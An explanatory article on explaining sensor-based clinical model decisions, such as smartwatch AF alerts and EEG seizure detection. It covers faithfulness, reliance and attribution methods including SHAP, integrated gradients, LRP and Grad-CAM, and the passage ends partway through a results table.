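# Explaining Sensor-Based Model Decisions to Clinicians and Users

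## What a sensor-based model decides and what an explanation is for

A sensor-based clinical model is a machine-learning program that takes a recording of the body and returns an alert, a label or a score. For example, a model might alert a smartwatch wearer to a possible heart-rhythm disorder, or mark a suspected seizure in a brain recording in hospital software. Many of these models are neural networks, which have far too many internal parameters for anyone to tell from them why a recording led to a particular output. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to supply that reason. In this field, an explanation is information shown with a model's output that is supposed to give the reason for it, such as a coloured stretch of the trace, a similar recording from an archive, or a sentence about the spacing of heartbeats.

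An explanation of a model's decision can misdescribe what the model computed. It can also describe the computation well enough but not help the doctor or the wearer notice when the model is wrong. Researchers study these two failures with different methods, and much confusion comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about the other.

### Signals and outputs

The electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A hospital ECG has twelve leads, which show the same heartbeat from different angles, while a watch has only one. *The electrocardiogram on the wrist*, a case report about a frightened wearer, describes a watch that stores a 30-second ECG and an app that classifies it as normal ("sinus") rhythm, atrial fibrillation, atrial fibrillation with a high heart rate, or poor recording. Watch alerts usually target atrial fibrillation (AF),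 an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers that raises the risk of stroke.

The electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, and a typical model labels each short window of the recording as seizure or no seizure. Wrist photoplethysmography (PPG) sensors shine light into the skin and measure the reflection, which changes as blood pulses through the arteries. Accelerometers measure acceleration along three axes, including gravity, and gyroscopes measure rotation. Models use these motion signals to produce activity labels and fall-risk scores. Depth cameras measure the distance to each point in view without contact with the body. Software estimates where the joints are in every frame, and a model turns the joint positions into an output such as a movement-quality score for a rehabilitation exercise.

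Devices often combine several sensors. In *Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-Based Health Monitoring*, Kuschel, Vieluf and colleagues (2026) trained a seizure detector on acceleration, skin conductance, skin temperature and heart rate from a wrist or ankle band, using data from 37 patients and 61 seizures. It classified 87.8% of time windows correctly, but half the windows in the test set contained seizures. Seizures take up a tiny part of a real day, so a much larger share of the detector's alerts would be false in daily use than in the test.

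Users often don't see a model's predictions directly. According to *Reconsideration on evaluation of machine learning models in continuous monitoring using wearables* (2023), a wearable can produce hundreds of predictions an hour, and the large heart studies run by Apple, Fitbit and Huawei used a counting rule to decide when to notify the user. Apple's rule required five consecutive irregular readings within 48 hours, Fitbit's required eleven in a row, and Huawei's required more than ten readings of atrial fibrillation within 24 hours. A full explanation of an alert would have to cover the counting rule as well as the model.

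### Why a trace is hard to check by eye

Researchers developed many explanation methods for photographs, where explanations are easier to check than they are for body signals. If a classifier labels a photograph "dog" and the explanation highlights the lawn, anyone can see that there is a problem.

Decisions based on sensor data are hard to explain partly because the recordings are so long. A ten-second hospital ECG sampled 500 times a second holds 60,000 numbers across its twelve leads. In the seizure data of Kuschel and colleagues, a 60-second window has 1,920 time points per sensor, and with a new window every 30 seconds, a day of wear would yield 2,880 windows. Having several channels adds to the difficulty because the meaning of one can depend on another. A jump in heart rate, for example, means something different during violent shaking than at rest. When an explanation highlights several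 regions or sensors at once, the user cannot tell which combination mattered or whether their order in time mattered. Kuschel and colleagues write that such highlighting methods "often raise more questions than they answer" on time series.

A harder problem is that the decisive pattern may not occur at any particular moment. *Explanation Space* (Rezaei, 2024) gives the example of a signal's dominant frequency, which belongs to the whole stretch and can't be seen at any single point. *Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025) demonstrated this with a model so small that the researchers knew exactly how it worked. The inputs were two classes of plain waves, one oscillating about once a second (1 Hz) and the other about four times (4 Hz). They built the classifier by hand from two filters, one passing frequencies below 2.5 Hz and the other passing those above, so that each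 class activated its own filter and left the other near zero. A standard map of importance over time marked points at regular intervals along the wave, and the rule is very hard to guess from those marks. When they computed importance over frequencies instead, for the same model and inputs, all the weight fell on 1 Hz for the slow wave and on 4 Hz for the fast one.

Joint positions from a depth camera are a partial exception because software can draw them as a moving stick figure, but a quality score still depends on angles and timing that few people can judge at a glance.

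Even cardiologists often misread ECGs or disagree about them. *Human-like visual computing advances explainability and few-shot learning in deep neural networks* (2025) ranks electrical signals from the body among the hardest data for clinicians to interpret, because they vary over time and between people and pick up noise easily. *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information* cites a meta-analysis in which the median accuracy of ECG reading was 42% for medical students and 74.9% for cardiologists. In *Assessment of real-time electrocardiogram effects on interpretation quality by emergency physicians*, senior emergency physicians and cardiologists agreed on major abnormalities in only 66% of 905 ECGs. In *Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children*, three physicians' first readings of children's ECGs matched in 71% of cases. The tasks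 differ, so the percentages are not comparable. But a doctor's own reading of the trace is often wrong, which limits its value as a check on a model's explanation.

### Who needs the explanation, and for what

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that a system needs no explanation if its errors have no serious consequences, or if people have studied and validated it so well in practice that they trust its output. They argue that the need for explanation comes from incompleteness, meaning that the designers could not fully specify what they wanted. Designers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and they may optimize it for a stand-in for the real goal. For example, a program tuned to control cholesterol may ignore whether patients will stick to the treatment. Incompleteness differs from ordinary uncertainty,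 which people can quantify. Explanations are one way to reveal these gaps.

The gap an explanation needs to fill depends on the user. A clinician wants to know whether the output is right for this patient and whether to treat, test further or do nothing. She has other evidence, such as the history and the raw trace, but little time. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that an explanation for a bedside decision must be quick to understand, whereas a scientist may have hours to study one.

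A wearer has to decide whether to seek care, usually with no training. In *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals*, 32 of 76 people who had received an irregular-rhythm notification from an Apple Watch reported anxiety about it. Of the 59 who then sent in at least one watch ECG, 52 were in normal rhythm. Atrial fibrillation (AF) comes and goes, so a normal ECG afterwards does not prove the notification wrong. In *Patient experiences with a smartwatch 1L-ECG versus traditional Holter monitoring*, one patient telephoned the out-of-hours doctor after the app reported a possible arrhythmia, while another felt anxious, put it down to stress and held back. Wearers also know how they feel, which a clinician does not, and *Wearing Trust* (2026) treats this bodily experience as part of how older adults judge a health wearable. How a wearer feels is a weak check for AF, because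 the condition often causes no symptoms.

A developer looks for faults across thousands of recordings and cares less about any single recording. The same explanation would therefore help each user differently, as the false alerts in *False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches* show. Fifteen of 85 participants received atrial fibrillation (AF) alerts from a Samsung watch, and for ten of the fifteen, an ECG patch worn at the same time found no AF. Of the 35 false alerts, 19 came from a noisy pulse signal over a normal heartbeat and 11 from other irregularities such as premature beats; the cause of the remaining five is unknown. An explanation that separated noise from a real irregularity could prompt the wearer to tighten the strap and the developer to add a signal-quality check. A clinician could use it to decide which alerts to follow up with an ECG.

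### The basic terms, applied to one ECG alert

Suppose a watch records a 30-second ECG from a 70-year-old man and the app reports atrial fibrillation (AF). Cardiologists recognise AF by irregular spacing between heartbeats and by the absence of the P wave, a small bump that normally precedes the tall spike of each beat. The app shows the ECG trace alongside the alert, with the tall spikes coloured red.

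An attribution scores each input feature or time point by how much it contributed to the model's output. Drawn over the signal, these scores form a heat map. Many attribution methods compare the input with a baseline, a reference input that stands for "feature absent". In an image, black pixels can serve as the baseline. Rezaei points out that time series have no well-defined equivalent, and in an ECG the obvious candidate, a flat line, looks like a stopped heart.

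The app could instead have given a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would have changed the output. For example, it could have said that evenly spaced beats would have led it to return normal rhythm. It could also have shown a prototype, a stored example that the model compares with the new signal, such as a strip from a patient with confirmed AF. An explanation is post hoc if software computes it after training for a model that wasn't designed to be interpretable. In an interpretable model, such as a short rule about beat spacing and P waves, the computation itself is the explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is a language-processing paper whose definitions are now used well beyond that field. It cautions that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same tests as any other claim.

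Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed. The red spikes are faithful if the model used them, for instance to time the beats. Some papers call faithfulness "correctness" or "fidelity", as Baer, Zhang and colleagues note in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026). Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since an explanation simplifies and so always loses something. Measuring the degree remains an open problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, reports that researchers have only indirect tests, whose results vary with the task and the model.

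Plausibility is how closely an explanation matches what an expert expects to see, whether or not it reflects what the model used. A cardiologist who sees the spikes marked in red will probably think of irregular spacing and find the alert convincing. If the model had responded to muscle noise between the beats, the heat map would be plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst combination for high-stakes decisions, because the reader mistakes the heat map for the model's reasoning.

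The opposite case occurs too. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) found that, for one ECG classifier, the signal's average level got the strongest score in 44.3% of samples. No cardiologist would diagnose from that, but the model may have used it. The scoring methods may also be at fault. *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026) checked the scores from 13 methods on ECG models against the parts of the trace that clinical guidelines name, and nine methods did worse than chance on at least one condition. Several popular methods tie the score to the size of the signal and so tend to favour tall waves, which means the man's spikes might be red only because they are tall. Poor agreement with guidelines doesn't by itself show whether the method is biased or the model relies on something unexpected, but a built-in bias towards tall waves is a fault of the method.

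Understanding is how well the user grasps what leads the model to its outputs. The usual test is forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output from its explanation. The man's doctor would look at a new strip with its colouring and predict whether the app will return AF, not whether the patient has it.

Reliance is what the user does with the output. A doctor, for example, accepts an alert and acts on it, or rejects it. Trust is an attitude, and Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* why measuring it is a poor substitute for measuring reliance. A person may trust a system highly without examining its advice case by case, or distrust it and have to rely on it anyway.

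An explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heat map highlights random meaningful words when the output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to reject outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model computed its output.

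### Four outcomes and a hundred alerts

An output is right or wrong, and the user accepts or rejects it.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output right | Correct decision | Under-reliance |
| Output wrong | Over-reliance | Correct decision (error detected) |

The error detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the user rejects. A hypothetical example shows why it needs to be reported separately. Of 100 alerts, 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and the same user handles them first without explanations and then with them.

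| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right alerts accepted | 72 | 78 |
| Right alerts rejected | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong alerts accepted | 10 | 16 |
| Wrong alerts rejected | 10 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 82 |
| Error detection rate | 50% | 20% |

With the explanations, six more correct alerts were accepted but six fewer errors were caught, so accuracy did not change. Whether that is a fair trade depends on how serious a missed arrhythmia is compared with an unnecessary work-up, which accuracy does not measure.

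*Beyond AI advice* (2026) offers a way to separate two things that such a table mixes together, how well a user tells right advice from wrong and how readily they accept advice of either kind. Counting only cases where the person at first disagreed with the model, it treats the acceptance of right advice as a hit rate (HR) and the acceptance of wrong advice as a false-alarm rate (FAR). In signal detection theory, discrimination is d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR), where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Bias is c = −½[z(HR) + z(FAR)], and a more negative value means a greater readiness to accept advice, right or wrong. Applied to all 100 invented alerts, d′ goes from 1.28 to 1.12 and c from −0.64 to −1.40. The user has become slightly worse at telling right alerts from wrong ones and far more willing to accept any alert.

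Real data can show a similar but weaker pattern. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while rejection of wrong advice stayed about the same (40.0% without explanations, 37.7% with them).

The definition of over-reliance affects which cases count. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, of which 16 measured decision accuracy, 13 over-reliance and 8 under-reliance. Under what they call the traditional view, accepting a wrong output always counts as over-reliance, even if the doctor would have made the same mistake alone. A newer approach records the user's own decision first and analyzes only the cases where it differed from the model's. This isolates the influence of the advice but discards the data from the other cases.

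Neither approach helps users who never receive an alert, because the explanation comes with the alert. *Reconsideration on evaluation of machine learning models in continuous monitoring using wearables* notes that in the Apple study, 404 of 929 notified users reported a new AF diagnosis, but so did 3,070 of the 293,015 who received no notification.

### Three levels of evaluation

Studies of explanations differ in kind because testing on real decisions is expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the tests into three levels.

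Computational tests, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call "functionally grounded", involve no people. Kuschel and colleagues, for instance, removed the signal components that their method ranked highest and counted how often the predicted class changed. Such tests require few resources and mostly address faithfulness. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once studies with people have shown that the measured property matters, or while a method is still immature.

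In "human-grounded" tests, lay people do a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations, predicting the model's output, or saying what would have to change for the output to change. Baer and colleagues recruited 200 people online to predict a simulated classifier's decisions on artificial curves, which they used so that participants could not rely on medical knowledge or visual intuition. This gives a clean measure of understanding, but the task is somewhat removed from clinical practice.

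In "application-grounded" tests, domain experts do all or part of the real task, and researchers measure results such as the errors the experts catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that the comparison should include explanations written by humans. These tests provide the most direct evidence on reliance, but also the scarcest. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had novice participants and seven used a simulated model instead of a real one.

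Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted the levels of evaluation to inform one another, and in 2017 they listed as an open problem which computational measures predict success in which real applications. Nine years later, Baer and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet tested, at controlled levels of faithfulness, whether a more faithful explanation helps people understand the model better.

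## Explanations that score parts of the signal

The red spikes on the watch trace described above are typical of an attribution method's output. Each method has its own definition of a contribution, so two methods can give different scores for the same model and recording even when both calculations are correct.

### Changing the signal and running the model again

Occlusion is the simplest method. The analyst covers a short stretch of the signal, for instance by setting it to zero, runs the model again and notes how far the output falls. Repeating this along the trace gives a score for every position. If the output for atrial fibrillation (AF) is 0.90 on a full strip and 0.55 with the third second covered, that second gets a score of 0.35. Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie recount in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) that the original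 work on images used a grey patch as the cover. Occlusion needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any kind of model.

Scoring a signal by covering one part at a time works poorly when the evidence repeats. An irregular rhythm runs through a whole strip, so covering one beat leaves plenty of other irregular beats. Every beat may then score close to zero, even though the beats together decided the output.

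*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which explains a single prediction from any classifier by fitting a simple model around it. For a signal, the software cuts the recording into segments, makes many copies with a random selection of segments replaced in each, and runs the original model on all of them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which segments were left in place, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original recording. The coefficients of the linear model are the attributions. LIME picks the linear model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L is the mismatch between g and the original model f, π is the weight for closeness, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

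Richards (2023), in *Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks for Pre-Symptomatic Pathogen Exposure Detection*, applied LIME to wearable data in an undergraduate project that was not peer-reviewed. The project identifies three problems with moving LIME from images to signals. First, a heart-rate trace has no obvious pieces, unlike a photograph, which divides into patches that a viewer can recognise. Second, signals have no standard content to replace a removed segment. Third, the number of replaced patches is a usable measure of how close an altered image is to the original, but the same count for a signal ignores where in the recording the replaced segments lay. Richards used LIMESegment, an earlier adaptation that looks for boundaries between repeating and unusual patterns and fills the gaps with a steady background frequency taken from the same trace. A different choice at any of these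 steps would change the coefficients.

LIME has two further weaknesses that are not specific to signals. If the model's output hardly changes across the altered copies, LIME finds nothing important. Its coefficients also may not add up to the output, because LIME weights the copies by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* which weights would make the coefficients add up, and these coefficients are a version of Shapley values.

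### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. In an explanation the players are features, and the payout is the model's output. Let F be the set of all M features, and let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are known. The value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

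where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is what feature i adds to the set. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

A hypothetical fall-risk model has two inputs, gait speed and stride-time variability (how much the duration of a stride varies from one to the next). Its score is 0.20 when neither input is known, 0.35 with variability alone, 0.30 with speed alone and 0.60 with both.

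| Order in which the features become known | Variability adds | Speed adds |
|---|---|---|
| Variability, then speed | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Speed, then variability | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.225 | 0.175 |

The values sum to 0.40, the rise from 0.20 to 0.60. Separately, the two features raise the score by only 0.15 and 0.10. The remaining 0.15 appears only when both are known, and the Shapley method splits it equally between them. A clinician who sees 0.225 and 0.175 cannot tell that more than a third of the rise came from the combination. For the same patient, occlusion would have given 0.30 and 0.25, which sum to 0.55 because occlusion counts the joint effect twice.

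Exact calculation needs the model's output for all 2^M sets of M features. There are four sets for two features, about a million for 20, and a number with more than 1,500 digits for the 5,000 time points in one lead of a ten-second ECG. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the framework that Lundberg and Lee proposed, therefore relies on approximations. The best known, Kernel SHAP, follows the same steps as LIME but uses the weights that recover Shapley values. These weights are largest for copies that keep nearly all or nearly none of the segments. With ten segments, a copy that keeps one segment has 70 times the weight of a copy that keeps five.

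Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so SHAP also needs a definition of "not known". In principle, v(S) is the model's average output over all recordings that share the known values. The software usually fills in the unknown values from a background set of other recordings instead, which treats the known and unknown parts as independent.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how much the output would change if one input changed very slightly. Neural-network software computes the gradients for all inputs in a single backward pass, so they are a quick starting point for an attribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a one-input model to show why the gradient alone isn't enough. The output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no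 credit, even though it raised the output from 0 to 1. Similarly, when a seizure detector is already certain, the gradients can be near zero even for the parts of the signal that made it certain.

Their remedy is to add up gradients along the way. The software starts from a baseline x′ and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. The attribution for input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

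where F is the model and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, the distance is 2, and the attribution is 1, as it should be. The attributions always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over small steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the exact result, and they advise developers to check that the attributions sum to the difference in output. A study of depression detection from EEG, *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), used 100 steps. The number of steps does not depend on the recording's length, which is a large advantage for signals. The method requires gradients, so it doesn't apply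 to models such as random forests, whose output changes in jumps.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both divide the full difference between the model's output and its baseline output among the inputs, but they can divide it differently. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is 0 for both. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the first input, because that input is the smaller one all along the straight path from the baseline. The Shapley values are 0.5 each, because raising either input alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

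### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the model's output score, which it treats as the total relevance. Each neuron passes its relevance to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. For example, a neuron with a relevance of 0.6 that received contributions of 2 and 1 passes back 0.4 and 0.2. This repeats layer by layer until all the relevance lies on the time points of the signal.

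This takes only one forward and one backward pass, but the software needs access to every layer and a rule for each type of layer. The simple proportional rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, so developers use modified rules, and the heat map depends on which ones they choose. The heat map can also depend on the network's implementation. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of two networks that return the same output for every input but receive different LRP scores.

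According to Lundberg and Lee, LRP is equivalent to DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activity with a reference level, with all the reference levels fixed at zero. LRP therefore uses a baseline that the user cannot adjust, even though it appears to avoid the choice of one.

### One-dimensional Grad-CAM and its resolution

Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the input. Each filter produces a feature map, a record of how strongly it responded at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used the maps from the last convolutional layer, where the filters respond to the most complex patterns but the network still keeps track of position. For a signal, their two-dimensional formulas reduce to one dimension. With y as the score for a class and Aₖ(t) as the response of filter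 k at step t of T, the weight of the filter is the average gradient:

wₖ = (1/T) Σₜ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(t)

The heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero, an operation called ReLU:

L(t) = ReLU( Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(t) )

Suppose two filters have weights of 0.3 and −0.5. At a step where they respond with 2 and 1, the map shows 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Where they respond with 1 and 2, the sum is −0.7, but the map shows 0. A reader therefore can't distinguish strong evidence against the class from a stretch with no influence. In an AF alert, a few clearly normal beats could look the same as an uninformative stretch of baseline.

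The map has only as many steps as the last convolutional layer, and networks usually shorten the signal before it reaches that layer. If a ten-second ECG shrinks to 40 steps, each cell of the heat map covers 0.25 seconds. The QRS complex, the tall spike of a heartbeat, normally lasts about 0.1 seconds. Getnet and colleagues put the P wave, which comes before the spike, at under 0.12 seconds and the T wave, which follows it, at about 0.16. So a single cell can contain both the P wave and the spike. In an AF alert, a map this coarse cannot show whether the network responded to the missing P wave or to the spike.

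The software stretches the map to the length of the signal and smooths the transitions, so readers don't see 40 separate blocks. *Robust and Generalizable Atrial Fibrillation Detection from ECG* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM consistently highlighted the P-wave region in AF recordings, and presents this as a sign that the model had learned the clinical criterion. It notes that the stretching may cause mild smoothing or small shifts in position but describes the pattern as robust. How well that claim holds depends on the size of the cells. In the 40-step example, a shift of half a cell would move the colour most of the way from the P wave to the spike.

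Developers can influence the map's resolution when they design the network. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) covers a condition in which an extra electrical pathway activates the heart's lower chambers too early. The size of the map in this study depended on how far the filters moved at each step and on how the leads entered the network. When the leads entered in parallel, the map had one value per time step for all of them together. When the researchers joined the leads end to end into one long signal, the map showed which lead mattered and when.

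Another approach combines the coarse map with a finer one, as *Designing ECG Monitoring Healthcare System with Federated Transfer Learning and Explainable AI* (2021) did for ECGs. Selvaraju and colleagues had done this for photographs by multiplying Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, a detailed gradient map. The result looks sharp, but its detail comes from guided backpropagation, which they reported gives nearly identical maps for different classes. The combined map may therefore locate the ECG's waves precisely without showing as precisely which ones favoured the diagnosis.

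These methods require very different amounts of computation. The figures below are for one ten-second ECG, with all leads covered together and illustrative settings.

| Method and setting | What it needs from the model | Work for one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, 0.1-second cover moved by 0.05 seconds | Outputs | 199 extra runs |
| LIME, 1,000 altered copies | Outputs | 1,000 runs |
| Exact Shapley values, 20 segments, one background recording | Outputs | 1,048,576 runs |
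| Integrated gradients, 100 steps | Gradients at the input | 100 forward and backward passes |
| LRP | Weights and activity of every layer | One forward and one backward pass |
| Grad-CAM | Activity and gradients at one convolutional layer | One forward and one partial backward pass |

A wearable that analyses 2,880 windows a day, like the seizure detector of Kuschel and colleagues, would need about three billion model runs a day to compute exact Shapley values with 20 segments per window. Explaining only the alerts would take far fewer runs, but it would leave out the events the model missed.

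### Segments, neighbouring samples and frequencies

Grouping time points into segments makes LIME and SHAP fast enough to be practical, but it requires choosing where to cut the signal. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of cutting with four classifiers on five datasets, which included hand gestures, eye movements and a weightlifting exercise. The number of segments mattered more than the method of cutting. Equal-length segments did as well as or better than most of the algorithms that search for natural boundaries, and they require no such search. In an ECG, however, equal-length segments can split a heartbeat, which makes the explanation harder to read even if it scores well in a computational test.

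Papadeas and colleagues also corrected a common error in drawing the results. If software gives a segment's value of 0.30 to each of its 100 time points, the points add up to 30. They instead divided the value by the segment's length, so each point gets 0.003. A ten-point segment with a value of 0.10 then gets 0.01 per point and looks more intense than the longer segment, although it contributed less in total. The correction improved the scores most when segment lengths were very uneven. Readers still need to know whether a colour shows a segment's total value or its value per point.

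Neighbouring samples cause a separate problem. In an ECG sampled 500 times a second, they are two milliseconds apart and almost equal, so covering a single sample removes hardly any information, but it may create a sharp notch that does not occur in real heartbeats. Covering a longer segment removes more information but can still make the signal unrealistic. When SHAP fills the segment from another person's recording, the heartbeats in the replacement do not line up with those around it, so the altered trace can contain two beats in quick succession or a long pause. If the model detects irregular rhythm, the replacement itself may introduce the irregularity. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected in 2017 that mixtures of input and baseline unlike anything in the training data could distort Shapley values, and signals with a rhythm seem especially prone to this.

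The choice of background recordings also affects importance maps. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) tested this by keeping one recording fixed in each of four datasets and changing only the background set ten times. Kernel SHAP's maps changed the most. The paper's proposed method, which treats a group of related channels over a stretch of time as one unit, produced similar maps throughout. Stable maps are easier to use, but stability doesn't show that they are correct.

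Developers can also score frequencies rather than moments in time. Kechris and colleagues point out that integrated gradients expresses importance in the same domain as the input, so if the input is a list of voltages over time, the scores refer to moments. To score frequencies, the developer converts the signal into frequency components and places the reverse conversion in front of the model. The model still receives the original signal and needs no retraining, but integrated gradients now scores the frequency components. This works for any conversion that software can reverse exactly.

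Converting the whole recording to frequencies can show that 4 Hz mattered, but not when it occurred. Converting short windows restores the timing but makes the frequencies less precise, since a one-second window cannot separate frequencies much less than 1 Hz apart. Kuschel and colleagues add that frequency scores help only when the bands mean something to the reader. EEG specialists already describe brain activity in named bands, but few wearers could use the information that 0.8 Hz in their wrist acceleration raised a risk score.

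### What counts as absent

Most of these methods compare the signal with something else, such as a baseline, a background set or the values used to cover part of the signal. Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline that scores near zero for the class in question and contains no signal, such as a black image for photographs. In body signals, these two requirements conflict. A normal ECG scores near zero for AF but is full of signal. A flat line contains no signal, but the model may give it any score because it has probably never been trained on one.

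A baseline of zero often has a physical meaning. An accelerometer also registers gravity, so a device lying still on a table reads 1 g, and it reads zero on every axis only in free fall. Using zero as the baseline for a fall detector would therefore mean comparing the wearer's movements with something close to the event the detector is supposed to find. Zero is also a poor baseline for heart rate. Kuschel and colleagues note that a network trained on real heart rates may respond to a row of zeros simply because it is unlike the training data, and they always keep a component based on the training average in the signal. *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024) gives a similar example from particle physics, a rotation angle for which zero describes a specific arrangement of the apparatus.

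The physical signal that a "zero baseline" represents depends on preprocessing. Many developers subtract the average from each channel, which makes zero the average reading. Others rescale each channel to run from 0 to 1, which makes zero the lowest reading. Readers therefore need the preprocessing details to interpret a zero baseline in a publication.

Researchers use several alternatives to a zero baseline. The EEG depression study computed integrated gradients twice, once with a zero baseline and once with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the training data. The noise kept the general level of an EEG but none of its patterns over time. Papadeas and colleagues compared zero with the average training recording and found that the two did about equally well in most cases. Where they differed clearly, the average tended to do better, which the researchers attributed to its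 being more realistic, but on one gesture dataset different baselines scored best on the two quality measures. For ECGs, however, if the recordings start at different points in the heartbeat, their waves largely cancel, and the average comes out close to the flat line it was meant to replace.

Getnet and colleagues recorded wearable ECGs from 54 people during seven activities, from sitting to running, and explained a network that recognised the activity with 98.5% accuracy. They used an ECG recorded while sitting as the baseline, since cardiologists also judge changes against a resting trace. If the two traces start at different points in the heartbeat, a spike in one lines up with a flat stretch in the other and produces large but meaningless scores. They therefore shifted the resting trace by up to one heartbeat and kept the position where it best matched the active trace. They then divided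 each interval between beats into four equal parts and added up the scores in each. The parts containing the T and P waves almost always scored higher than the parts around the spike.

The researchers explain this by saying that exercise changes the P and T waves but leaves the spike mostly unchanged. That is plausible, but the formula also contributes to the result. Integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between input and baseline, so the scores are, as the particle-physics paper puts it, "blind to the common information". A spike that looks the same at rest and during a walk scores near zero even if the network depends on it, for example to time the beats. The scores show why the output was "walking" rather than "sitting", which is narrower than showing why it was "walking". Shifting the trace also cannot correct for a faster heart rate. At 140 beats a minute, two beats fit into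 the time of one at 70, so only some of them can line up.

### Attention weights and HealthCAT

Some networks already compute values that resemble an explanation. A transformer rebuilds its representation of each time step as a mixture of all the steps, and the attention weights are the proportions of that mixture. Displaying them takes almost no extra computation. However, large weights on the hour after midnight in a sleep model do not necessarily mean that this hour decided the output.

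Attention weights need careful interpretation. An attention weight has no sign, so a heavily weighted hour may have counted for the output, against it or hardly at all, depending on what the later layers did with it. The weights are also the same whichever class one wants to explain. After the first layer, each step contains a mixture of the others, so a large weight on step 40 no longer refers only to what the sensor recorded at step 40. Information can also bypass attention. Sundararajan and colleagues made this point about recurrent networks, where information can also reach the output through the memory cell and the recurrent state. The shortcut connections in a transformer do something similar.

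Yu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *HealthCAT*, try to repair the first two faults by combining attention with gradients. For time step t and class c, their score is

sₜ = Σₗ aₜₗ · (∂y_c / ∂hₜₗ ⊙ hₜₗ)

where hₜₗ is the representation of the step in layer l, y_c is the score for the class, aₜₗ stands for the attention weights averaged over the layer's parallel attention units, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists of numbers element by element. The software then adds up the elements to get one number. The gradient supplies a sign and ties the result to a class, as it does in Grad-CAM, but negative values survive.

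HealthCAT was tested on two datasets. The first contains a week of wrist acceleration data from 206 adolescents in the Pacific Islands, summarised as the time spent each hour in sedentary, light, and moderate-to-vigorous activity. The model predicts whether an adolescent's body mass index is in a healthy range for their age and gender. The second contains one night of wristband data from 100 adults, summarised by the minute, and the model predicts whether a person has at least five breathing interruptions an hour. HealthCAT reached F1-scores of 0.822 and 0.808, higher than a plain transformer and two recurrent networks. F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of positive outputs that are correct.

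To test the explanations, the researchers set the lowest-scoring time steps to zero and compared the result with that of zeroing the same number of randomly chosen steps. The table gives the F1-scores of the HealthCAT model, averaged over 100 trials.

| Steps set to zero | Activity data: lowest-scoring | Activity data: random | Sleep data: lowest-scoring | Sleep data: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
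| 25% | 0.728 | 0.695 | 0.720 | 0.699 |
| 50% | 0.718 | 0.669 | 0.713 | 0.674 |
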